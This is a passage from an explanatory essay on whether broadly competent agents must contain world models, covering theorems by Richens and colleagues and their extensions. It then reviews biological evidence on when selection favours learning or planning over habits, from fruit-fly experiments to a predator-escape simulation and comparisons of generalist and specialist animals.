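If the light changed at k = 40 with 50 attempts, the estimate would be about 0.8. An imperfect system may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off the estimate can be. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole world model. Each attempt takes two steps and the light takes one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101.

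Here P is a probability, not the training power from earlier, and P̂ is the observer's estimate. The theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P = 0.5 and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the error at depth n = 11 is at most √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. At n = 101, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the estimate is within about 0.07 of P if the guarantee holds to a depth of 1,001.

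The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P = 0.01, then at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than P. A system could therefore meet the standard and still treat a rare event, such as a burst pipe at the clinic, as impossible. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a competent system has learned about the situations where fixed habits are most likely to fail.

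The proof requires competence only at the either-or goals, about 50 for each transition in this example, not at every goal up to depth n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the concern that competence at every goal is too much to require. It proves that for any failure rate below 1, there is some depth at which an imperfect policy that responds only to the current state and the goal will exceed that rate. The paper therefore examines one transition at a time. An agent that is good at the goals involving a particular transition must hold accurate information about that transition, but may be badly wrong about others. That can be enough in practice. An agent that shops online, for example, has to know what happens when it submits the checkout form, but it can be wrong about pages it never needs.

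### Immediate goals, and a test

At n = 1 the bound divides by zero and gives no information. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem showing that no other method could do better in this case. Even if a policy is perfect at every goal that must be achieved in the next step, an observer who knows the whole policy can't place any limit on any transition probability.

This is because a short-sighted policy only has to rank its actions. Suppose the clinic's system tries to fill the next slot by phoning a patient instead of texting. An observer can infer only that phoning works at least as well as texting. The success rates could be 90% and 80%, 9% and 8%, or equal. A short-sighted system could still have a world model under the theorem, but it can do its job perfectly without one.

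Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their procedure. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and 0.066 for those with the most. With goals of depth 200, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031, and deeper goals hardly reduced them further. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates, but the procedure still worked.

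The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can tolerate uneven competence, but weak evidence about how world models arise, because the agents were model-based. The designers built each agent to estimate transition probabilities from its experience and use them to choose actions, so the experiment recovered models that were there by design. Recovering a world model from agents with only model-free learning would be stronger evidence.

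### Chance, hidden states and memory

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent can now choose its actions partly at random, and it doesn't have to see the true state of the world. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided that δ is below one half. δ has to be below one half because an agent that chose between the green and red lights by tossing a fair coin would always do at least half as well as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomize, Cifuentes also found a set of simpler goals for which the error shrinks faster, as (log n)/n. Each of these goals offers a choice between only two sequences.

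The result holds even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart. Cifuentes explains that, after choosing a light, the best policy for these goals can move at random, because it will eventually get back to the right state and the goals set no deadline. The only "reasoning" is in the first choice, when the agent calculates which goal is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes warns that the theorem might not hold if taking longer carried a penalty. And if the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state, the agent could be perfect without knowing how the underlying world works.

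Those limits are serious for anyone applying the theorem to real work, where deadlines matter and people judge success by what they can see. They also show that the theorem requires little foresight, since a system can satisfy it by making one comparison and then wandering at random.

Broad competence may also mean working in many environments. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to do well in several environments without being told which one it is in. They prove that if two environments look the same in some state but call for different actions there, a nearly perfect agent must have different memories when it reaches that state in each environment. Suppose patients at one clinic respond to texts, and patients at another respond only to calls. The two calendars look identical, so a system that serves both clinics has to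 remember how earlier patients responded.

This requirement comes from breadth itself, but it is modest. The system could meet it by remembering which clinic it is in and having two habits, texting at one clinic and calling at the other. To recover the transition probabilities from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough to estimate how well each action would serve a rich set of test goals.

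### From a world model to an agent

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes a policy that already pursues goals, so it can't explain why a broad system would come to pursue them. It may not apply to a service that translates letters, corrects code and explains tax forms, because such a service may have no sequence of states to steer through. The theorem does rule out a system that reliably reaches many long goals without any information about the consequences of its actions.

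A system can hold that information without using it to plan. The clinic's system could contain a table with 51 rows, one for each value of k, and a color in each row. An observer could work out P from the row where the color changes, so the table contains a piece of a world model in the theorem's sense. But when the system runs, it only looks up a row and predicts nothing. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The term "world model" is also used loosely. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that it covers everything from simulators to video generators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

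The compression argument can fill part of this gap. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, so a full table of lights would need about 100,000 rows. Storing 2,000 probabilities and calculating which goal has the better odds would be much shorter, and a system that did this would be planning. But this is again an argument about efficiency, so it gives reason to expect planning only where training favors the shorter design.

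In all of these theorems the goal is an input, and the policy responds to whatever goal it receives next, so none of this produces a standing goal. An agent could meet the strictest version of the standard and still drop each goal as soon as it had achieved it.

The theorem can also apply to a collection of services, because it treats an agent as a rule that maps histories and goals to actions, regardless of what carries out the rule. The clinic's booking, billing and reminder services, together with their orchestrator, count as one policy if they can jointly reach long goals. The collection must then contain a world model, meaning information about what its actions lead to, but no single part has to contain all of it. The booking service might hold information about how long visits take, and the reminder service about who turns up. If each service handles only immediate goals, the orchestrator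 may hold most of the information. If that orchestrator is a human receptionist, much of the world model may be in the receptionist's head. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer one large agent to many services.

The theorems also suggest that the length of tasks matters more than their number. A world with 20 states has more than a million possible sets of target states. A policy could be perfect at reaching any of them in one step, from every starting point, and still reveal no transition probability, but about 50 goals of depth 101 are enough to estimate one. Long tasks don't always require a world model, since the delivery robot could get through any list of stops with 400 habits. A system needs a world model when it has to choose between long courses of action with different chances of success, as the maintenance robot does when it decides whether to attempt a repair or look for an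 engineer.

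## When does natural selection favor planning over fixed habits?

The theorems establish what information a capable system must hold, but not whether selection would produce a system that plans with it. Biologists have studied a related problem for decades, though mostly for learning rather than planning. They ask when an animal does better by adjusting its behavior than by relying on inborn responses.

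### Complexity, change and reliable cues

In *Naturalism and teleology*, a chapter of a book first published in 1996, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2012) gives a general answer called the *environmental complexity thesis*. It holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent cope with complicated surroundings. Cognition here covers far more than planning. Biologists often use the word for any way of acquiring, storing and using information.

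The thesis is plausible, but it doesn't specify which kind of cognition a complex environment will favor. An insect with twenty kinds of enemy could simply evolve twenty escape reactions. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths contrast the thesis with signal detection theory, which suggests that cognition exploits regularities in the environment through built-in biases. For example, if predators are deadly and false alarms do little harm, an animal may do well to run from every rustle in the grass.

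The biologist David Stephens proposed a more specific condition in 1991. According to the summary in *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994), learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within a generation. If the best action never changes, natural selection can build it in, so animals don't need to learn it. Learning is also less useful when the best action changes from hour to hour, because what an animal learned in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon.

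In an invented example, an insect eats ten meals in its life, each from plant A or plant B. At any time, a meal from one plant is nutritious and earns 1 point, while a meal from the other earns nothing. An insect with a fixed habit always eats A. A learner picks its first plant at random, then stays with a plant if it tastes good and switches if it tastes bad. The learner's larger brain lowers its lifetime score by 1 point.

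| Illustration: which plant is nutritious? | Fixed insect's average score | Learner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 8.5 |
| A or B at random, changing only between generations | 5 | 8.5 |
| The same, but taste is no guide to nutrition | 5 | 4 |
| A or B at random, changing at every meal | 5 | 4 |

The learner does better than the fixed insect only when the good plant changes between generations, stays the same within a lifetime, and can be recognized by taste. When the good plant changes between generations, the average of 5 also overstates how well the fixed insect does. It scores 10 in half of the generations and 0 in the others, and a family line that scores 0 even once may die out.

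There is a simple rule behind these numbers. Let f be the probability that the inborn choice is right, r the probability that the choice suggested by experience is right, and c the cost of learning in the same units. Learning pays when

r − c > f.

If the inborn choice is right 90% of the time and experience is right 80% of the time, the insect with the fixed habit does better than the one that learns, even if learning takes no time or energy. So selection favors learning only if experience is more reliable than the inborn choice, not merely informative.

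Niemelä, Vainikka and colleagues (2012), in *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence …*, predict that flexible behavior will do best where conditions vary moderately. They expect fixed behavior where conditions don't change or change too much for the animal to keep up. They drew this framework from earlier work and had not tested it. In their account, how much change is too much also depends on how much information the animal can process.

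In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) describe a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial, but they warn that "change" means different things in different models. One important difference is whether the average result of an action shifts over time or individual results vary around a steady average. Learning quickly is worthwhile when the average shifts, but when results vary randomly it is better to learn slowly, so that one unlucky meal doesn't outweigh fifty good ones.

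Evolution may also fail to produce learning where it would increase fitness. In the simulations in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, populations under the same conditions sometimes evolved very differently. Some lost the ability to learn even though keeping it might have led to higher fitness, and some of those later evolved it again.

### Fruit flies bred to learn

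Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki tested the theory on fruit flies, which can produce a new generation every two weeks. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes the procedure:

1. For three hours, about 150 flies could lay eggs on orange jelly or pineapple jelly. One of the two contained quinine, which tastes bitter and which flies avoid.
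2. For the next six hours, the flies had fresh dishes of both jellies, without quinine.
3. The experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs that flies laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter.
4. The bitter fruit alternated from one generation to the next.

A fly had more offspring if it remembered which fruit had been made bitter with quinine. An inborn preference for either fruit would help in one generation and hurt in the next. Eight populations lived under these conditions, and eight control populations lived under the same conditions without the quinine.

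At the start, the bitter taste had no detectable effect on where flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently favored the right fruit. When the experimenters left out the quinine, selected and control flies made similar choices, so the selected flies had not evolved a new inborn preference.

The selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. One 45-minute session with the bitter jelly was enough to change their choices, while control flies needed three to five sessions. The selected flies still avoided the fruit three hours after training, but the control flies showed no detectable avoidance after two hours. After seven sessions, the control flies did just as well in an immediate test, so selection had improved an ability the flies already had.

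Selection on this one narrow task produced a fairly general improvement in learning what to avoid. The selected flies did better with apple and tomato, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment. Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that they were also better at learning to avoid an odor paired with violent shaking.

Wild flies had not already evolved to learn better, even though the population evidently had the genetic variation to do so. Part of the reason is probably that flies selected for better learning compete less well as larvae when food is scarce. The experimenters put ten eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed strain. When food was plentiful, selected and control larvae did about equally well. When it was scarce, control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, but selected flies made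 up only about 55% in theirs. These larvae had not yet had to learn anything about fruit, so the disadvantage came from having the ability rather than from using it.

Selected flies that had to learn repeatedly over several days laid fewer eggs than selected flies that did not. The selected females also lived 15% shorter lives than controls, although Kawecki notes that this may matter little in nature, where few flies reach old age. Conversely, *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies from populations bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young.

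Mery and Kawecki's main experiment used only one pattern of change, so it couldn't show when selection would favor fixed behavior. In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), a dissertation supervised by Stephens, Aimee Dunlap-Lehtilä varied both the reliability of experience and how consistently one action was best (r and f above). Over 30 generations, the combination of the two determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. A second experiment varied which kind of cue was reliable. After 40 generations, flies had become better at learning about whichever cue, odor or color, was reliable in their population.

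These experiments are unusually direct evidence because the researchers controlled the selection pressure and observed what evolved. They support Stephens's theory. But Mery also found that learning ability can evolve in a constant environment, so the boundary between conditions that favor learning and conditions that favor fixed habits may be less sharp than a payoff table suggests.

### Flexible behavior without planning

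However, none of these flies had to plan. A fly that has learned to associate pineapple with bitterness has replaced one habit with another, and it can avoid pineapple without comparing what would happen after each choice.

Even quite sophisticated flexibility can arise this way. Leimar, Quiñones and Bshary (2023), in *Flexible learning in complex worlds*, simulated learners modeled partly on the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger fish and has to learn which "clients" make the best meals. The learner keeps an estimate w of the value of each feature of a client, such as its size or color. After each meal, it updates the estimates for the features that were present:

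w′ = w + α(R − Q),

where R is the reward it received, Q is the reward it expected from that client, and α is the learning rate. If the reward was better than expected, the estimates go up. Some learners had a constant α, and others had one that rose or fell with the recent pattern of errors.

In one test, the simulation repeatedly swapped which of two options was rewarded. Learners with an adjustable learning rate recovered faster after each swap. Only their learning rates had risen, though the result could look like an understanding of the swaps. The adjustable rate did not help in this way when each stage introduced a new pair of options. Learners with or without an adjustable rate lost only a small share of the available rewards after moving from a simple environment to a more complex one, so the wider range of conditions had not made planning necessary.

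Inferring planning from flexible behavior is therefore risky. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, observe that researchers often treat flexibility as the best evidence of planning, although simpler mechanisms can frequently explain the same behavior. They don't conclude that the simpler explanation is always preferable, and suggest checking whether distantly related animals have evolved the same ability in similar environments, which could make the more complex explanation more credible. Another approach is to build one agent that plans and one that follows fixed habits, give them the same problem, and see which survives.

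### A chase across a grid

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (2020), Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver used a simulation to test whether the move from water to land, about 380 million years ago, could have favored planning. Animals can see roughly a hundred times farther in air than in water, which gives them more time to think before a predator arrives. Mugan and MacIver placed a simulated prey animal on a 15-by-15 grid. It had to get from a fixed starting point to a fixed place of safety, at least fourteen moves away, before a predator caught it.

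The predator started at a random place and didn't plan. It chased the prey three quarters of the time, moved at random otherwise, and was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. The prey had a complete map of the grid and an accurate model of the predator's behavior, but it couldn't always see the predator. When it couldn't, it kept track of the places where the predator might be.

The planning prey used tree search, the method behind game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. Before each move, it simulated moving in various directions, simulated the predator's replies, and estimated which move was best. Then it moved, observed the result and planned again. Mugan and MacIver let it simulate 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 states before each move. Even with 5,000 states, it could look only about six moves ahead, because four directions at each step give 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 different sequences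 of six moves.

The habit-driven prey instead picked a complete route that had worked before and followed it to the end. It was more likely to pick routes that had brought higher rewards on earlier successful runs. If it could see the predator at the start, it picked from routes that had worked against a predator in that position. Once it had picked a route, it ignored everything the predator did.

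The first simulations used an empty grid as a rough model of open water. The prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Seeing farther raised its chance of survival and made additional planning more useful. But the successful routes were simple and nearly always alike, mostly keeping to the edges of the grid. At every visual range, prey that replayed those routes survived about as often as prey that planned with 5,000 states.

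Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight, as a rough model of land. They generated 20 grids at each of ten levels of clutter, 200 in all. They measured clutter by entropy,

H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p),

where p is the share of squares that contain an obstacle. Entropy is 0 for an empty grid and rises to 1 when half the squares are blocked.

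| Clutter | Entropy | Approximate share of squares blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0–0.3 | 0–5% | No significant difference |
| Middling | 0.4–0.6 | 8–15% | Planning clearly better |
| High | 0.7–0.9 | 19–32% | No significant difference |

At low and high clutter, the successful routes were again much alike, so a stored route worked well. At medium clutter, open areas lay next to closed ones, as they do in a savanna, and the prey had several promising routes. The best one depended on what the predator did next. The planning prey hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay out of sight, and lured the predator to one side before slipping past on the other. The habit-driven prey could not change course when the predator did, and it died much more often.

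Planning also depends on reliable cues, as learning does. In the grids with the most varied escape routes, planning became much less effective when Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's vision to a few squares. The planning prey then survived about as often as a habit-driven prey with long vision, and it no longer hid. It often lost sight of the predator and had to plan against an average of all the places where the predator might be.

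The prey also didn't have to plan all the time. Mugan and MacIver built a hybrid prey that followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when it entered or crossed well-connected ones. Its survival rate was not significantly different from that of prey that always planned.

### Why the habits came from the planner

Mugan and MacIver took the habit-driven prey's routes from the planner's successful runs at 5,000 states, rather than having the prey learn them by trial and error, so that both kinds of prey would start with equally good knowledge. If the habits had come from separate training, a poor result might have meant only that the training was too short. Because the routes had already worked, their failure at moderate levels of clutter shows that a route that worked before can fail when the predator moves differently.

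The same choice limits what the ties show. In open and very cluttered grids, habit did as well as planning after a planner had found the routes. This shows that the prey could stop planning once it had good routes, but not that it could have found them without planning. In nature, trial and error or many generations of selection might find them, especially when they are as simple as "keep to the edge", but the simulation did not test this.

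The habits were also unusually rigid. A real habit can be a response to the current situation, such as "if the predator is on the left, go right", and a prey animal with many such habits could react as the chase unfolded. A grid of 225 squares has only about 50,000 combinations of prey and predator positions, so model-free learning could in principle find a good move for each, although a hidden predator would make this harder. Mugan and MacIver did not compare planning with habits of this kind, so their result is strong evidence that fixed sequences fail at middling clutter, but weaker evidence that only planning succeeds there.

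But such a table of responses would suit only one arrangement of obstacles. By the compression argument, an animal that lives among many arrangements could therefore gain even more from planning when a chase is unpredictable.

Other features of the simulation favored the planner. Its map and its model of the predator were accurate, and the predator waited while the planner chose a move. Real planning takes time and energy. Mugan and MacIver note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, while a habit takes the same small amount of computation each time. In open and very cluttered grids, where planning and habit gave equal survival, the extra time and energy would favor habit. But a planner that could look more than six moves ahead might have gained a larger advantage in moderately cluttered grids.

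### Standard answers and unfolding events

An animal that faces a wide range of conditions can still have a standard response to each. For example, it might live in fifty places, some open and some full of obstacles, with one reliable escape route in each. It would need to recognize where it was and remember the route, which could require a good memory but not planning. Similarly, the cleaner fish has many clients that differ in value, and it can learn the value of each from experience.

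Even a very narrow task can lack a standard answer. The prey in the simulation only had to reach safety. At middling clutter, a single grid with a single predator was enough to make planning valuable, because the right move depended on the predator's last one. In this model, selection favored planning only when the right move depended on unfolding events of that kind. Adding more open grids to the animal's range would have given it more routes to remember but no reason to plan.

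The result depends partly on both animals knowing the whole grid in advance, so the prey never had to cope with an unfamiliar place. Mugan and MacIver suspect that planning first evolved in calmer situations than a chase, perhaps among early mammals that found their way by smell. An animal entering a new territory might plan a path around a predator's den or toward an insect nest, then follow the same path by habit once it proved reliable. Planning would be useful only for a while in any one territory, but an animal that kept moving into new ones would keep needing it, which is one reason to look for planning in generalist species.

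## Do generalist animals think more flexibly than specialists?

If a varied life favors flexible thinking, generalist species should be better at it than specialists. Biologists have tested this in primates, bats, birds and bees, though mostly with simple tasks, such as giving up a habit that has stopped working or finding a way into an unfamiliar box.

### Self-control in 36 species

*The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest comparison, which tested whether 567 animals of 36 species, most of them primates, could resist a tempting response that would fail.

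In their "cylinder task", an animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube for ten trials. The animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and bumped into the side of the tube. In the "A-not-B task", an animal found food in the same container three times. It then watched someone put food there and move it to another container. The animal failed if it still searched the old container.

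Across the 23 species that took both tests, scores on the two tests correlated at r = 0.53, so MacLean and colleagues averaged them. Absolute brain volume predicted the averages best. Among primates, species reported to eat more categories of food also scored higher. Neither the share of fruit in the diet nor the size of the social group predicted the scores.

Brain volume and breadth of diet together explained 80% of the variation in the primates' average scores. Breadth of diet accounted for 59% of the variation that brain volume left unexplained, while brain volume accounted for 28% of what breadth of diet left unexplained. These are large effects, but they come from only about 14 species, so adding a few more species could change the percentages a lot.

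The scores seem to reflect behavior outside the laboratory. Field researchers had more often seen the primate species that did well on the tests invent behaviors, use tools or deceive each other, even after a correction for how much each species has been studied.

### New techniques and new foods

Testing hundreds of bird species would be impractical, so ornithologists have counted published reports of birds doing something new. Ducatez, Clavel and Lefebvre did this in 2015 for more than 700 species. They found that birds with broad diets had larger brains and more "technical" innovations, meaning new ways of getting food, according to *Persistence associated with extractive foraging explains variation in innovation in Darwin's finches* (Ibáñez de Aldecoa, Tebbich and Griffin, 2023).

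In the Galápagos, ground finches have eaten a new food, the placentas of sea lions, while woodpecker finches use a technique, getting insects out of holes with twigs and cactus spines. A bird that already eats many things might try one more without any special ability, so a link between broad diets and new foods would be weak evidence of flexible thinking. A link between broad diets and new techniques is stronger evidence. Overington and colleagues had also found in 2009 that technical innovations accounted for the relationship between innovation and relative brain size in birds.

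These surveys cover far more species than any experiment could. But a report that a bird used a new technique doesn't show how the bird found it. The bird might have predicted that a twig would work, or it might have poked at things until an insect came out.

### Bats in a crawling maze

*Foraging Ecology Predicts Learning Performance in Insectivorous Bats* (Clarin, Ruczyński and colleagues, 2013) compared three closely related European bat species. One hunts insects over open water, which changes little from night to night. The other two hunt near the ground or vegetation, where good feeding places change with the plants.

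The experimenters put 22 bats in a maze of plastic boxes and tubes that they had to crawl through, which was equally unnatural for all three species. All of them learned to find mealworms in one box at about the same speed. The experimenters then blocked that box and let the bats feed only in the opposite one. Most of the bats from changeable habitats tried a new tube on the first night, but most of the water-hunting bats took at least two nights, and one took 78 trials.

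This fits the theory that changeable conditions favor learning over fixed habits. But once the water-hunting bats had found the new box, they learned to return to it as quickly as the others. The groups differed mainly in how long they kept trying the old place. The water-hunting bats also seemed slower to learn a route with two turns, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.055), and the bat that had taken 78 trials was among the fastest to learn it.

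The experiment also compared habitats rather than diets. Clarin and colleagues mention other work in which a bat that specializes in nectar foraged more efficiently at artificial flowers than a generalist that also eats fruit and insects.

### Two mouse lemurs from one forest

Mouse lemurs allow a more direct comparison. The grey mouse lemur and Madame Berthe's mouse lemur live in the same forest in western Madagascar, and both forage alone at night. The grey mouse lemur scores about 0.63 on a standard scale of dietary breadth. Madame Berthe's mouse lemur, the specialist, scores only 0.12 and gets most of its food from the sugary secretions of one kind of insect larva.

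Henke-von der Malsburg, Kappeler and Fichtel (*Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species*, 2021) caught 120 mouse lemurs from a generalist species and 34 from a specialist species, tested them for a few nights and released them. The two species differed on 13 of 21 measures, and each did better on about half of those.

| What the lemurs had to do | Which species did better |
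|---|---|
| Open a box of food with several lids, and keep trying | Generalist |
| Learn and remember the way through a maze | Generalist |
| Cope at first when food moved to a new position | Generalist |
| Learn which shape or position hid food | Specialist |
| Relearn over repeated sessions after the rewarded shape or position changed | Specialist |
| Reach around a transparent cylinder | No difference |
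| Pull food in with a string, or choose the string with food attached | No difference |

Which of the two species appears more flexible can depend on the measure used. When food moved to a new position, the generalists' scores initially changed less than the specialists' did, but the specialists then reduced their errors faster. Researchers use both measures as signs of flexibility.

Henke-von der Malsburg and colleagues also looked for a general intelligence factor, which would show up if lemurs that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. They found none in either species. "Flexible thinking" may therefore be several abilities that evolve separately, and a varied life could favor only some of them.

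An earlier experiment with the same two species gave a different result for puzzle boxes. In *Are generalists more innovative than specialists?*, Henke-von der Malsburg and Fichtel (2018) gave 24 generalist and 12 specialist lemurs a box that opened in three ways. The species did equally well at the first two, opening a hinged door and pulling out a drawer. The experimenters then blocked the pulling mechanism, so the lemurs had to push the drawer and go around to the other side for the food.

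The last puzzle seems the best test of flexibility in this experiment, because the lemurs had to replace a technique that had just worked. Seven of the ten specialists that reached it learned to solve it, compared with six of the twelve generalists. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the specialists also succeeded in a significantly larger share of their attempts. In both species, lemurs that gave up the old technique sooner were more likely to find the new one.

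### Solving problems by not giving up

Ibáñez de Aldecoa and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 39 Darwin's finches. The cactus finch and the woodpecker finch have specialized diets, and the small and medium ground finches have broad ones. Each bird got a transparent box that it could open by sliding a door, pulling out a toothpick, pulling a drawer or lowering a flap. Once a bird had used one method six times, the experimenters blocked that method.

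The specialists first opened the box in fewer trials than the generalists. Cactus finches needed about 3 trials and woodpecker finches about 4, while medium ground finches needed about 5 and small ground finches about 17, not counting two that never opened it. Persistence predicted how soon a bird first succeeded, but its reaction to unfamiliar objects and the number of methods it discovered, which was the measure of flexibility, did not. The specialists touched the mechanisms about seven times per trial, and the generalists three or four times.

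Both specialist species get much of their food by digging it out of bark or cactus with their beaks, which takes persistence. Ibáñez de Aldecoa and colleagues therefore attribute the result to how the birds feed rather than to how many foods they eat. Their experiment can't fully separate the two explanations because it included no specialists that feed without digging and no generalists that dig.

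Persistence could also explain why finches and lemurs gave opposite results. In the 2021 lemur experiment, the generalists were more persistent and opened more lids. Among the finches, the specialists were more persistent and opened the box sooner. Persistence does not require flexible thinking and may even work against it, because an animal that rarely gives up may also keep using a method that no longer works.

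### Bees that stopped taking part

Many of these experiments use unfamiliar objects, which may put specialists at a disadvantage before they have had to learn anything. Kashetsky, Raine and Forrest (2025), in *Cognitive tasks could be biased towards generalists*, encountered this problem with wild bees. They placed each bee in a small vial with a blue strip of paper and a yellow one. One color came with sugar water and the other with salt water. After seven rounds, they offered both colors with plain water to see whether the bee still chose the color that had come with sugar water.

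Kashetsky and colleagues combined their results with those from an earlier experiment, giving them data on 154 generalist bees and 86 specialists. About two thirds of the generalists drank at least once, but less than a quarter of the specialists did. Only three specialists took part in the final test, compared with 51 generalists, so the researchers had to give up comparing the groups on that test. They found no difference in learning during the earlier rounds.

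This is weak evidence that specialists learn as well as generalists. Few specialists took part, and those that did may have been unusually bold or hungry. Neither group became more accurate at choosing sugar first, so the task may not have measured learning well.

Ibáñez de Aldecoa and colleagues also cite a comparison of 13 species of Darwin's finches, in which those with more varied diets were readier to explore new objects. Researchers who count only animals that approach the equipment may therefore compare typical generalists with unusually bold specialists, while those who count every animal that stays away as a failure may mistake caution for poor thinking.

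This problem probably does not explain the lemur results. In the 2018 experiment, exactly a third of each species never got used to the box, and the 2021 experiment found no difference in how often the two species touched new objects. It also cannot explain why specialist finches opened their box sooner.

### Brain size and shared ancestry

Researchers often use brain size as a stand-in for ability because it is much easier to measure. Bird and primate species with broad diets tend to have larger brains. But Kashetsky and colleagues note that specialist bees have larger brains for their body size than generalist bees. The specialists may need larger brains to recognize their host plants or to find their way.

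Brain size is also an unreliable guide to test scores. Asian elephants had the largest brains in MacLean and colleagues' study, yet all five failed the A-not-B task. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), three kinds of crow did about as well as great apes on a test of holding back a movement, despite having much smaller brains. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* (2017) concludes from these birds that absolute brain size may not be the best predictor across distantly related animals. How well brain size predicts scores also depends on whether researchers adjust for body size. In MacLean and colleagues' data, brain size relative to body size explained only 3% of the variation in average scores across all species.

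Shared ancestry causes another problem. Suppose ten species of monkey all eat many foods and do well on a test because they inherited both traits from one ancestor. They would look like ten pieces of evidence that the traits go together, but they should count as closer to one piece. MacLean and colleagues corrected for this with a family tree of the species they studied.

A comparison of two species can't make that correction. The two mouse lemurs last shared an ancestor perhaps nine or ten million years ago, and they also differ in body size and in how they survive the dry season. Any of these differences might affect a test. Clarin and colleagues partly avoided the problem by choosing two bat species from changeable habitats that are less closely related to each other than either is to the water-hunting species, so inheritance alone would not make those two similar.

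### A second look at the self-control data

In *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalyzed the data from MacLean and colleagues along with other primate experiments. They concluded that the cylinder task and the A-not-B task measure different abilities. Among 14 primate species, scores on the A-not-B task correlated with group size and the distance the group travels each day. Scores on the cylinder task correlated more strongly with the share of fruit in the diet.

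Only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the A-not-B task, but rodents and carnivores did about as well as monkeys and apes on the cylinder task. Dunbar and Shultz argue that the A-not-B task reflects the ability to give up an immediate reward for a better one later, which helps a large group stay together. They think the cylinder task has more to do with understanding how objects work.

If Dunbar and Shultz are right, the average score that MacLean and colleagues linked to diet mixed two abilities. But their reanalysis did not retest that link, because it measured the share of fruit in the diet instead of the number of foods. They also made no correction for shared ancestry, on the grounds that earlier analyses had found it made no difference, although MacLean and colleagues had found that closely related species tended to have similar scores. So the reanalysis gives good reason to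 doubt that the tests measure one general ability, but little reason to think that breadth of diet is irrelevant.

Other researchers doubt the tests themselves. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025) reviewed 143 papers in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*. They describe another reanalysis of the same data, which used individual animals instead of species averages and found no correlation between the tasks. They also report that pheasants with experience of transparent surfaces scored better on impulse-control tests, and that New Caledonian crows did about as well as primates on the A-not-B task after learning to follow food that a person moved. Untrained birds may fail that task because they don't follow human hands, rather than because they can't resist the container that held the food before.

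Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, objects that the results give no insight into the evolution of self-control. In Beran's view, self-control means choosing a better reward despite a drawback, such as a longer wait. Neither task offers that choice, because an animal that reaches for the wrong place gets nothing.

### Does cleverness come first?

Even a reliable link between broad diets and flexible behavior could arise in several ways. A broad diet might favor flexibility, because animals that eat many foods have more new problems to solve. Animals that are already flexible might instead broaden their diets by adding foods that others can't reach. Or a broad diet might supply the energy for a large brain that evolves for some other reason, such as social life.

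MacLean and colleagues discuss the possibility that diet merely supplies the energy a brain needs. They think this explanation is incomplete, because breadth of diet still predicted scores after they accounted for brain volume. That is a fair point, though volume is a crude measure of how much energy a brain uses and what it can do.

Some evidence suggests that flexibility comes first. Henke-von der Malsburg and colleagues cite research showing that more innovative or flexible species are better at colonizing new regions. Such species would become generalists partly because they were already flexible. Dunbar and Shultz also treat ability as a limit on how animals can live, and in their best-fitting model, self-control determines group size. But that model compares only living species, so it can't show which trait evolved first.

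Flexible thinking may allow animals to broaden their diets, in which case some kinds of broad diet may require it. Or eating many foods may favor flexible thinking, which would mean that a varied life tends to produce it. Both could be true, with each new food creating new problems and each improvement in problem-solving making new foods available. Testing each explanation separately would take something like the fruit fly experiments, with populations that live on varied or uniform diets for many generations. All of the studies here compare animals whose diets and abilities had already evolved.

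### Habits are enough for most of the tests

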